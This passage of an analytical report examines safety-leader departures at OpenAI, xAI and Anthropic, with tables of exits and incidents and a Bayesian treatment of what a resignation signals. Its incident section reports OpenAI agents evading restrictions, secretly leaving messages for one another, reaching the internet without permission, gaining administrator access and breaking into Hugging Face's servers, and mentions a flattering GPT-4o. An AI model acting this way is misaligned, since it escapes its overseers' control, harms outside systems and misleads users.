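| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, co-lead of Superalignment | 10 months | Resignation, post abolished | A new personal project | None known | Safe Superintelligence | None |
| Jul 2024 | Aleksander Madry, head of Preparedness | 9 months | Reassignment | None known | Other research | Stayed at OpenAI | Same month |
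| Aug 2024 | John Schulman, head of alignment science | 3 months | Resignation | Wanted hands-on alignment research | None known | Anthropic | Unknown |
| Oct 2024 | Miles Brundage, head of AGI Readiness | Unknown | Resignation, post abolished | Wanted to publish more freely | Supported his decision | Independent policy work | None |
| Mar 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, head of Preparedness | 8 months | Reassignment | Wanted to build things again | None known | Stayed at OpenAI | About 10 months |
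| Nov 2025 | Andrea Vallone, head of model policy | Unknown | Resignation | None known | None known | Anthropic | Unknown |
| Early 2026 | Ryan Beiermeister, safety executive | Unknown | Dismissal | **Disputed** | **Disputed** | Unknown | Unknown |
| Feb 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, head of Safeguards Research | Unknown | Resignation | Hard to act on values, no specific complaint | None known | Unknown | Unknown |
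| Feb 2026 | Norman Mu, safety team leader | Unknown | Unclear | None known | As for Ba | Unknown | Unknown |
| Feb 2026 | Joshua Achiam, head of Mission Alignment | 16 months | Reassignment, post abolished | Research was "wrapping up" | None known | Chief futurist at OpenAI until July 2026 | None |
| Jul 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro, head of Preparedness | 5 months | Reassignment, closing of team **disputed** | None known | Team still exists | Stayed at OpenAI | None named |
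| Sep 2026 | David Robinson, head of safety transparency | Unknown | Resignation | Launches too rushed for proper care | Improving its safeguards | Unknown | Unknown |

Of the 13 OpenAI leaders, seven resigned, four moved to other work inside the company, and OpenAI dismissed one. It is unclear whether the other, Heidecke, left by choice. Three of those who resigned went to Anthropic, and Scandinaro had come from Anthropic. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, mentions several other OpenAI staff who had moved to Anthropic. A departure that weakens one developer may therefore strengthen the developer that the leader joins.

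Most of OpenAI's safety leadership posts date from 2023. Its head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down that July. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), the company gave up looking for a replacement and divided the work among Safety Systems, which dealt with current products; Superalignment, which dealt with future systems more intelligent than people; and Preparedness, which tested models for severe dangers. Roth reported in *OpenAI has a new safety team* that OpenAI named Schulman, Weng and Madry as the heads of its technical safety work in May 2024, when it formed its board committee on safety. Six months later, none of the three was in the same job.

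The Preparedness team has had the least stable leadership. When OpenAI reassigned Madry in July 2024, it temporarily put Candela and Weng in charge, according to Tech Digest. Candela then ran the team until spring 2025, when he announced on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a healthcare team because he missed writing code. OpenAI told the publication Obsolete that he had been "really closely involved" in preparing the next version of its safety framework (*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*). Fortune reported that the company was still advertising for a head of Preparedness in late December 2025. Scandinaro took the job in February 2026.

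That gap of about ten months was longer than the one at Silicon Valley Bank, but the work continued. During the gap, OpenAI released GPT-5 and for the first time treated some of its models as High for biological danger, so somebody was still running tests and acting on the results. But that person had less standing than a named head of the team, and outsiders did not know who it was.

### Leike's disagreement with OpenAI

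Jan Leike gave the clearest reasons for leaving of anyone on the list. He led Superalignment with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and had promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power. Both resigned in the same week of May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". He added that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

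He also complained that his team had been "struggling for compute", as quoted in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. This complaint is more useful evidence than the remark about shiny products, because OpenAI knows how much computing power each team uses and could have published the figure. Fortune later reported that the team never received the computing power the company had promised.

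Lawfare's conclusion that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously goes further than the evidence. Executives can take a danger seriously and still doubt that one team's research deserves a fifth of the company's chips. Schulman, who took over the alignment work after Leike, left for Anthropic three months later and said explicitly that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research. He may have been polite, or the support may have improved, but his account makes it harder to treat Leike's as complete.

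Sutskever and Jan Leike left the same post in the same week, but only Leike gave outsiders a reason to worry about safety. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. He had also voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, so his departure has an obvious explanation that has little to do with Superalignment's budget.

Leike's complaint is more credible because making it was risky, as OpenAI's exit agreements at the time discouraged departing employees from criticising the company. He soon joined Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. In August 2026 he was still accusing OpenAI of neglecting safety, but by then he had worked at Anthropic for two years. His 2024 statements deserve more weight because he was describing events he had just seen.

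More junior staff were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff who had worked on the long-term dangers of AI had left (Fortune, 2024). So many departures are stronger evidence of a change at OpenAI than any one resignation, though the estimate depends on Kokotajlo's own judgment of who counted as safety staff.

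### Heidecke and the reorganisation

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over safety systems in 2024. He told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving, as the company put its safety teams under its research leadership. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo obtained by Wired's Zeff. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them more quickly, and that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever. Heidecke does not seem to have given a public reason for leaving.

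The order of events is unclear, which makes it harder to tell why Heidecke left. The Next Web described the reorganisation as following his exit in one sentence and as preceding it in another. He may have resigned in protest because he was about to lose independence, or he may have already decided to go and OpenAI used the opportunity to combine two departments. Executives may also have wanted a different person in charge. Gizmodo compared the job to playing drums in Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers, but also noted that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety checks to release products faster.

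An anonymous source described that summer's departures to Axios as an overdue clearing out of leaders who had performed badly, but did not say which leaders (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). Boards sometimes remove a weak risk officer to correct a problem, as Silicon Valley Bank apparently did, but no public evidence shows that this happened to Heidecke.

Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, first replaced Heidecke on an interim basis. By 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson was calling her "our head of safety", in a statement quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI does not seem to have announced a permanent appointment by early December, almost five months after Heidecke left. Perhaps Jain has the job and the company saw no need to announce it.

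### Robinson and the pace of launches

David Robinson led the transparency team within safety systems, which produced the safety reports for OpenAI's launches. He resigned in late September 2026 and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*), but that more capable models had made this method too dangerous. He pointed to the company's failure to stop its models from escaping during tests. He thought AI developers should learn from the people who run nuclear plants, who plan slowly and use layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

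OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, using more outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

Both accounts could be accurate. Robinson praised his colleagues but complained about the schedule, and a company can add safeguards every month while still giving staff too little time to use them properly. Withholding one model shows that OpenAI will sometimes accept a delay, but not how carefully staff work on the models it releases. Robinson was well placed to judge that, because a rushed test is hardest to hide from the person who has to describe it in public. He was less able to judge decisions made above him, and he did not run the company's safety work, although *OpenAI Safety Head David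 Robinson Resigns* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gave him that title.

Leike had objected to how OpenAI divided its resources, and the company's new safeguards would not have resolved that objection. The safeguards partly provide the additional layers of protection that Robinson wanted. He also wanted OpenAI to slow down, and it should become clearer over the next few launches whether the company does so enough to satisfy him.

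### The teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI closed three safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026, and each time the team's leader left or changed jobs. The Superalignment team lasted ten months, and OpenAI dissolved it almost immediately after Sutskever and Leike resigned.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and society were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, described the team's job as thinking about policies that would help both OpenAI and society. OpenAI closed the team when its leader, Miles Brundage, announced his resignation in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. According to Obsolete's *End of an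 Era*, he did not single out OpenAI for cutting corners, and he thought its leaders would agree with him about readiness. He also said that limits on what he could publish had contributed to his decision to leave.

Some journalists call Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, a much larger team that was supposed to get a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Mission Alignment had seven members when OpenAI closed it in February 2026, according to Tech Brew (2026). Its leader, Joshua Achiam, said the team's research was finishing and became chief futurist, a post he left five months later. OpenAI confirmed that the other members had moved to new roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

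Whether Preparedness was a fourth closure is disputed, but the Financial Times and OpenAI agree that separate leaders now handle cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI says they all report to Jain. Scandinaro moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. The Next Web pointed out that specialists close to the engineers may act on warnings faster than a central team would, but that no single team now looks at all the dangers together. If a model is slightly worrying in three areas, somebody may need to assess the combined risk, and that would probably have to be Jain.

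A team's work can continue after the team is closed, but OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to check whether the same research continues with similar staff and computing power. Each closure did, however, abolish a post whose holder was clearly responsible for raising a particular kind of problem. An employee who now wants to argue that OpenAI is unprepared for AGI has to do so alongside another job.

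### Departures from xAI and Anthropic

Jimmy Ba, one of xAI's twelve founders, led both research and safety until he left in February 2026 (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI later gave Mia Glaese the same double role. In a friendly farewell, Ba thanked Musk, predicted that self-improving AI systems could be running within a year, and said he wanted to rethink the big picture (The Decoder (2026)). Norman Mu, who had led a safety team, left the same week and wrote proudly of producing the company's first Risk Management Framework.

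Two anonymous former employees were angrier. One told The Verge's Field, in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, that many staff were disillusioned by the company's disregard for safety and its focus on sexual content. The other called safety "a dead org" at xAI. According to Ha (2026), in *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*, at least one of them had left before the February departures and so had no inside view of the company at that time. Musk said that a reorganisation had "required parting ways with some people". SpaceX, his rocket company, was also buying xAI at the time, and mergers often cause departures.

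Musk also replied that safety was everyone's job, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). Banks would agree, but they also have a second line of defence that checks the work of the people who take the risks. If an AI developer gives nobody that job, it no longer has a safety head whose departure people could notice.

In June 2026, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued the company, alleging that it had fired him for raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok. He alleges that the firing came in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to xAI's leaders (Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). Kim is not in the tables because he was not a safety leader.

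Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, but named no decision that he opposed. The letter could describe a serious failure at Anthropic or his own unhappiness with working life, so a board could do little in response.

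Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher without a leadership post, resigned in September 2026, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that this case differed from earlier resignations because senior colleagues openly agreed with Coxon. A count of departures would miss employees like Hubinger, who shared Coxon's fears but stayed.

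### How long safety leaders stay

Start and end dates are known for seven OpenAI team leaders: Leike, Sutskever, Madry, Schulman, Candela, Achiam and Scandinaro. They served an average of 8.7 months. The three heads of whole safety functions with usable dates, McCandlish, Weng and Heidecke, served an average of 15 to 19 months. This average is a range because Weng's exact start date is unknown. She took over between the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the end of that year.

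These averages overstate turnover because they include only people who have left. Jared Kaplan has been Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer since October 2024, and including his 26 months so far raises the average for whole functions to between 18 and 21 months. Tenures are also limited by the age of the posts, since nobody could have served five years in one created in 2023.

Counting departures per year in each post is fairer. Anthropic's RSO has changed once in about 39 months, or 0.3 times a year, which is roughly how often large banks seem to change their chief risk officers. OpenAI's head of safety systems has changed twice in 36 to 45 months, or 0.5 to 0.7 times a year. Preparedness had a permanent head for only about 22 months before August 2026 and lost three heads in that time, or 1.6 a year. With so few departures, one more or less would change any of these rates a good deal,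 but Preparedness still stands out.

OpenAI's other executives also leave quickly. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, announced her exit after eight months, and Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, stepped down for health reasons after about eleven. Chloé Bakalar became head of ethics in August 2025, according to CTech, and left within a year. Business Insider counted twelve executives who left in the first eight months of 2026, according to The Next Web. But Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, had been at OpenAI since 2018. A fair comparison would need the start and end dates of every executive, including those who stayed, and nobody seems to have published them. At xAI, six of the twelve founders had left by February 2026, so a founder there had an even chance of leaving whether or not they worked on safety.

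High turnover across a company makes a safety leader's departure less surprising, but the departure can still do harm. A new head of safety needs time to learn which tests are unreliable and which executives will listen, and one who leaves after eight months takes away much of that knowledge soon after gaining it.

### Incidents after departures

Several safety problems came to light soon after leaders left, and it is tempting to connect them.

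| Departure | Later event | Gap | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, Sutskever, Brundage, Weng and Candela, May 2024 to March 2025 | OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, April 2025 | 1 to 11 months | Flattery was not among the severe dangers that Candela's team tested for |
| Ba, February 2026 | Outcry over people using Grok to undress others in pictures, January 2026 | Event came first | He led safety when it happened |
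| Achiam, moved in February 2026 | OpenAI's agents began to evade restrictions, May 2026 | 3 months | No public evidence that his team monitored such agents |
| Heidecke, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 11 July 2026 | About 1 day after the news of his exit | The trouble began in May |
| Scandinaro, moved in July 2026 | OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, August 2026 | About 1 week | This was a cautious decision |
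| Robinson, September 2026 | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | A few days | This was also a cautious decision |

No public incident seems to have any clear connection with Sharma's work at Anthropic.

The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest example of why an incident that follows a safety leader's departure may not result from it. Wired reported the exit of Heidecke, OpenAI's safety head, on 10 July 2026, and the next day OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. But the agents had already broken several limits in May and June, while Heidecke still had his job. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to 12 May, when an agent that was supposed to work alone left a note for others in a shared software store. An agent reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and by late June the agents had administrator access to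 the store.

This does not mean Heidecke was to blame. One OpenAI team noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a security alert on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board. They fixed the store and restarted the tests. Warnings had not reached the right people, much as at some of the failed banks, and OpenAI has not said whether Heidecke's staff saw the behaviour or missed it. To show that his departure made things worse, someone would have to identify a check that lapsed because he was leaving.

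Chance alone would also produce many such sequences. In 22 of the 30 months from June 2024 to November 2026, at least one of the OpenAI leaders in the tables had left or changed jobs during the previous three months. An incident in a randomly chosen month would therefore have had a 73 percent chance of following a departure or job change within three months, even if these changes had no effect.

Departures and incidents can also share a cause. Chen's memo described faster training and shorter release cycles, which could exhaust safety leaders and leave more flaws in the models. Resignations and accidents would then rise together, and keeping the same safety leader would do little good unless the company also slowed down.

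Deciding which incidents belong in the table also requires judgement, because people disagree about how bad an event was. After the Hugging Face break-in, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that OpenAI should explain why its model had not reached the Critical threshold, while another expert thought the threshold might require a more serious kind of attack (Fortune, 2026).

### Which departures become public

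OpenAI accounts for 13 of the 17 people in the tables, partly because journalists watch it closely. Wired's article on Heidecke invited current and former employees to contact the reporter from a non-work device, and The Verge did the same for xAI. OpenAI has also given its safety teams memorable names and publicly appointed their leaders, so closing one of these teams makes headlines. A company that spreads the same work across unnamed groups can reassign their managers without outsiders noticing.

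News coverage can also make departures look more sudden than they were. In mid-August 2026, Axios listed the exits of OpenAI's head of safety and its chief futurist alongside two executive departures from that week, although reporters had covered both safety exits five weeks earlier.

The tone of a departure affects its publicity more than the rank of the person leaving does. Coxon held no leadership position, but his post went viral, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge in public attention to AI risk in the following days. Calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies added to that attention. Anthropic's change of Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024 attracted far less notice, although it put a new person in charge of the company's whole safety framework. Every company has probably had similarly quiet handovers that went unrecorded.

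Company size affects which departures are reported at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Each is, or belongs to, a large corporation with thousands of managers, and most managers' departures get little attention outside the company. Meta has not identified a single post responsible for the dangers of its models, so it has no obvious head of safety whose departure would be noticed. Microsoft and Google DeepMind have named some of the people in charge, so outsiders could notice if one of them left. The lack of reported exits is therefore weak evidence that these companies keep their safety leaders longer.

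## How much a departure reveals

A safety head's departure should usually make outsiders a little more worried about a developer, and occasionally a lot more. Outsiders can't directly observe whether the developer has a serious safety problem that it is failing to fix. A departure is evidence of such a problem if safety heads are more likely to leave when there is one. But some safety heads also leave developers that have no such problem, and the more often they do, the less any one departure reveals.

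### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 percent, for example, is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The rule is:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines the likelihood ratio as the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The University of Dundee's *Updating odds* explains that evidence with a ratio of 1 should change nobody's mind, because it fits both possibilities equally well. The study of directors who left unexpectedly suggests that the ratio is above 1 for departures by some people with inside knowledge. Nobody seems to have estimated it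 for safety heads, so the numbers in the following example are only illustrative.

Suppose that 20 percent of developers have a serious unaddressed safety problem, and that each of them has a 50 percent chance of losing its safety head in a given year, compared with 25 percent for other developers. The likelihood ratio for a departure is 50 ÷ 25, or 2. A departure doubles the odds that a developer has such a problem from 0.25 to 0.5, which raises the probability from 20 to 33 percent. A year without a departure has a likelihood ratio of 50 ÷ 75 and lowers the probability from 20 to 14 percent.

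Some people who leave also say that they disagreed with the company about safety. Suppose this happens in 15 percent of years at developers with a problem and in 2 percent of years at the others. Such a departure is then 7.5 times as likely at a developer with a problem, and seeing one raises the probability of a problem to 65 percent.

| What happens in a year | Chance if there is a problem | Chance if there is none | Likelihood ratio | New probability of a problem |
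|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure with a stated safety disagreement | 15% | 2% | 7.5 | 65% |
| Departure for an unknown reason | 50% | 25% | 2 | 33% |
| Departure without a stated safety disagreement | 35% | 23% | 1.5 | 28% |
| No departure | 50% | 75% | 0.67 | 14% |

With these inputs, 30 percent of developers lose their safety head in an average year, close to the rate at which large US banks seem to change chief risk officers.

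The result depends heavily on the starting probability. After a stated disagreement, someone who started at 5 percent should move to 28 percent, and someone who started at 50 percent should move to 88 percent. These two people may never agree about the developer, but better data on departures would help them agree about the likelihood ratio.

### Departures with a common cause

Two independent departures each double the odds that the developer has a problem, together raising the probability from 20 to 50 percent. Departures are independent here if one doesn't make the other more likely once we know whether the developer has a problem.

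Two departures from the same reorganisation fail this test. Suppose the reorganisation has made both jobs less attractive, so that once the first leader has gone, the second has an 80 percent chance of leaving if there is a problem and a 60 percent chance if there is none. The second departure has a ratio of 1.33, and the two together raise the probability to 40 percent. If the reorganisation was certain to remove both people, the second departure leaves the probability at 33 percent. A planned share sale can have a similar effect. Chang described one of OpenAI's safety exits in July 2026 as part of a series of departures before its expected listing.

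Courts have made serious mistakes by treating connected facts as independent. *Statistics and probability for advocates* (2019), by the Royal Statistical Society and the Inns of Court College of Advocacy, describes the trial of a Californian couple for a 1964 robbery. A mathematics professor multiplied the probabilities of six characteristics, including the man's beard and his moustache, to get odds of 1 in 12 million. But men with beards often have moustaches too, and an appeal court overturned the conviction. In the Netherlands, an expert calculated a chance of 1 in 324 million that so many deaths and emergencies would coincide with the shifts of a nurse, Lucia de Berk. Statisticians who used better methods and allowed for natural variation put the chance at 1 in 26. A court acquitted her in 2010.

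People make the same mistake with news. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found in experiments that many people treat related signals as independent and so change their beliefs too much. A reader would make this error by counting ten articles about one resignation as ten separate pieces of evidence.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) presents the departures of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI, and those of Jan Leike and Lilian Weng in 2024, as parts of one pattern. If they are, they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent departures would be, because Anthropic's founders worked together and presumably discussed their concerns. Weng's departure may not belong in the pattern. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) mentions a report that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve its successors. She may think the company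 has changed since 2024, but her return makes it less likely that she left in protest.

### Leaving and protesting

A safety head who sees a problem can leave, or stay and argue. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the best-known account of this choice in 1970. He called leaving an organisation "exit" and trying to change it from within "voice", and he thought loyalty made people more willing to try voice first.

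Hirschman worried that exit could weaken voice. When unhappy parents move their children from a public school to a private one, the public school loses its most determined critics, and its officials may welcome their departure. The same could happen at an AI developer. After the most worried staff leave, fewer people remain to object to the next launch or resign over it. A quiet year after a wave of departures is therefore less reassuring than the 14 percent in the example suggests.

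A departure can also encourage current employees to speak publicly. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", Nolan reported. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. The letter is harder to dismiss as the complaints of former employees, because most signatories presumably wanted to keep their jobs.

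But these warnings were mostly about the whole industry. They may justify more concern about every developer, but they do little to help an outsider tell which one is hiding a specific problem.

Hirschman at first assumed that voice requires sacrifice and that exit generally does not. In a later essay on *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, he argued that speaking out can sometimes be a benefit in itself. A safety head who leaves gives up pay, access to test results and any influence over the next decision, while one who protests may damage their career. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework only 25 percent for its speak-up culture, noting that its policy on raising concerns guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation.

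Silence is hard to interpret. *An exit, voice and loyalty model of politics* presents a formal model in which people stay and say nothing because they are powerless, whatever they think of the organisation. A safety head who has been quiet for three years may be satisfied with the company, or may expect a successor to be worse.

### Which signals reveal the most

Six kinds of event could suggest a problem. The ratios below are guesses, and their order matters more than their exact values.

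| Signal | Illustrative likelihood ratio | Probability of a problem, starting from 20% | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal after a warning | 12 | 75% | The person was bad at the job |
| Resignation with a specific, checkable claim | 9 | 69% | The person saw only part of the picture |
| Long vacancy | 2.5 | 38% | Few people are qualified |
| Downgraded post | 2 | 33% | The company wants safety staff closer to research |
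| Move to a rival | 1.5 | 27% | The rival offered more money or better work |
| Routine exit | About 1 | About 20% | Retirement, illness or a planned handover |

A dismissal after a warning is the strongest signal, but only if the warning was serious, the dismissal came soon afterwards and the company did little about the problem. It then suggests that a qualified person saw a serious problem and that the company removed the person instead of fixing it. A warning alone is weaker evidence because good safety heads give warnings all the time, so almost any dismissal will follow one. Outsiders seldom know at the time whether all three conditions are met, as the case of Washington Mutual showed.

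A specific claim is more informative than a general complaint because the company could disprove it if it were false. An unhappy employee of any developer could write that its values have slipped, but a claim about computing power, like Leike's, is riskier to invent. If the company has records that would settle the question but chooses not to release them, the claim becomes more credible.

A long vacancy may be a sign of neglect, and it can also leave problems unfixed. Difficulty in recruiting is a good explanation for three months without a safety head, but a weaker one for ten. A vacancy means little if an experienced deputy fills in and has the authority to delay a launch.

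Downgrading a safety post ranks slightly below a long vacancy as a warning sign, because somebody usually remains responsible for the work and integrating it with research can have benefits. A downgrade that also ended the safety head's access to the board would rank higher.

A move to a rival reveals about as much as any other quiet exit, because AI researchers change employers so often. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reported figures from the data company Zeki showing that 25 percent of the researchers and engineers who had left Google DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. The direction of a move is also weak evidence of safety concerns. According to a report by the investment firm SignalFire, covered by Fortune (2025), engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than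 the reverse. Showing that safety concerns led OpenAI's safety leaders to move to Anthropic would require showing that safety leaders moved there more often than comparable engineers did.

A truly routine departure reveals almost nothing. But companies describe many departures as routine, so a bland announcement alone does not show that a departure was routine.

### Pay, exaggeration and silence

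The most common objection is that high pay and rival offers explain the departures. Axios reports that some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies go public, and that some expect AI to make their skills less valuable. People also leave developers without a problem for such offers, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. If the yearly chance of departure were 60 percent with a problem and 40 percent without one, a departure would raise the probability of a problem only to 27 percent.

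Ordinary turnover also differs between companies. SignalFire found that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the staff it had hired over two years, Google DeepMind 78 percent and OpenAI 67 percent. According to Zeki, OpenAI hired 5.7 researchers and engineers in 2025 for each one who left, and Anthropic hired 22. If both companies grew that year at their average rates since 2022, OpenAI lost the equivalent of about 21 percent of the staff it had in January, and Anthropic about 7 percent. A departure from OpenAI is therefore less surprising than one from Anthropic, and probably weaker evidence. But if worries about safety are one reason people leave OpenAI, adjusting for its high turnover would hide some of the evidence of those worries.

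The best way to answer the objection about pay is to compare safety leaders with other senior researchers at the same company in the same months. Pay and share sales affect both groups, so a higher departure rate among safety leaders would need another explanation. The other motives that Axios lists, such as access to computing power and influence over what gets built, can also be safety concerns when the person leaving runs a safety team.

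Leavers may also exaggerate because they have a grievance, want publicity or have joined a competitor. The example allows for this by assuming that 2 percent of healthy developers lose a safety head who complains about safety in a given year. If the figure were 6 percent, a complaint would raise the probability to 38 percent instead of 65. Nobody knows the real figure, which is a good reason to check what a leaver says before reacting strongly.

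One commenter on the forum post *The number of safety focussed researchers employed by OpenAI is dropping rapidly* cut their estimate of how much core safety work OpenAI was doing, probably by more than half, after several departures and the news about Superalignment's missing computing power. That news was better evidence than the departures, since other commenters disagreed about how many people had left.

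Safety officers may stay because they are content or have come to share the executives' views, which limits what an observer can learn from a long tenure. If a developer has a problem but its safety head sees nothing wrong, that person may be no more likely to leave than a safety head at a developer without one. A year without a departure would then leave the probability of a problem at 20 percent. An observer can learn more by asking whether a long-serving safety head has ever delayed a launch or published an embarrassing result.

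Confidentiality prevents some people who leave from explaining why. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most public information about developers' practices comes from what the developers choose to disclose. Howie Lempel listed people who had left OpenAI but warned readers not to draw strong conclusions from the list, partly because staff often can't discuss departures in public. He also had not counted new hires in the same way.

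Confidentiality makes a quiet exit more worrying but doesn't weaken an open complaint as evidence. Suppose that only a third of those who would have complained can speak, whether or not their developer has a problem. Complaints then occur in 5 percent of years at developers with a problem and 0.67 percent at others, so the ratio is still 7.5. But the quiet exits now include people who wanted to complain, so a quiet exit raises the probability of a problem to 32 percent instead of 28. Many people would probably miss this. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) found that some people in experiments corrected for information they could not see, while many ignored it completely.

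### When developers know that people are watching

If investors and regulators start to treat departures as warnings, developers will have a reason to prevent departures whether or not they fix any problems. The simplest way is to pay people to stay. Established AI companies reportedly use cash packages worth up to seven figures to attract and keep researchers (Fortune, 2026), so a large payment to a safety head would not look unusual.

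Such payments could even make a departure a sign that a developer is less likely to have a problem. If developers with a problem paid enough to cut their yearly chance of losing a safety head to 15 percent, while the chance at other developers stayed at 25 percent, a departure would lower the probability of a problem from 20 to 13 percent. Observers who still treated departures as warnings would then investigate developers that were less likely to have a problem.

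A developer could also take the easier course of appointing a safety leader who is unlikely to object, and that person's long tenure would look like stability. Or it could move a critic to another job with a good title, as Lehman Brothers did, and announce no departure. Observers should therefore count reassignments as well as departures, and look at evidence that is harder to fake, such as how much computing power the safety team gets and whether executives follow its advice.

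If outsiders watched departures, safety heads would also have more power. A safety head whose resignation would alarm investors could threaten to resign unless the company allowed two more months of testing. If the company agreed, it might fix the problem without anyone outside hearing about it. The resignations that still happened would be those where the threat had failed, so they would be more worrying on average. But a safety head could use the same threat to get a pay rise, and a company that had given in once would probably look for a more obedient successor.

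### How many developer-years a test would need

A proper test would follow many developers, record which of them had serious safety problems, and compare how often each group lost its safety head. With the inputs in the example, it would need about 175 developer-years, where one developer followed for one year counts as one. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of years with a problem, *n*, when there are four years without a problem for each year with one:

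*n* = [1.96 × √(1.25 × *p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ 4)]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the chance of departure in a year with a problem (0.5), *p*₂ is the chance in a year without one (0.25), and *p* is the overall chance (0.3). The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 set the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent and the chance of detecting a real difference at 80 percent. The answer is about 35 years with a problem, and so 140 without.

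The seven developers compared earlier would take 25 years to supply that many. So far, reasonably complete dates are public for only two posts, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's head of safety systems, which together cover six or seven developer-years and three departures. Even if all seven developers had published full records for three years, the 21 developer-years would probably include only about four with a problem. A test on so little data would miss a real difference of this size more than four times in five.

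Counting only departures with a stated safety disagreement would not help much. Each one is stronger evidence, but they are so rare that the test would still need about 175 developer-years of data. If the true chances of departure were 35 and 25 percent, the test would need about 1,000 developer-years.

These figures are also optimistic, because they treat each year at the same company as independent. Researchers would also have to find out which developers had problems, and a departure attracts journalists and investigators, who may uncover a problem that would have stayed hidden at a developer without a departure. Departures would then seem to predict problems better than they do. To avoid this, auditors would have to examine every developer equally closely.

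Banks are better suited to such a test because the 50 largest US bank holding companies provide 175 bank-years of data in three and a half years.

### What an observer should do

The response to a departure should depend on the cost of the response as well as the probability of a problem. Asking the company a question costs almost nothing, so it is worthwhile after any departure. An audit needs more justification. If an audit costs $5 million and would prevent $20 million of expected harm if there is a problem, it is worth paying for when the probability of a problem is above 25 percent. In the example, a quiet exit would just justify the audit, and a stated disagreement would easily justify it. If the possible harm is in the billions, an audit is worth its cost at much lower probabilities, and the developer should be audited regularly, whether or not anyone leaves.

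| Signal | First question | Reasonable response |
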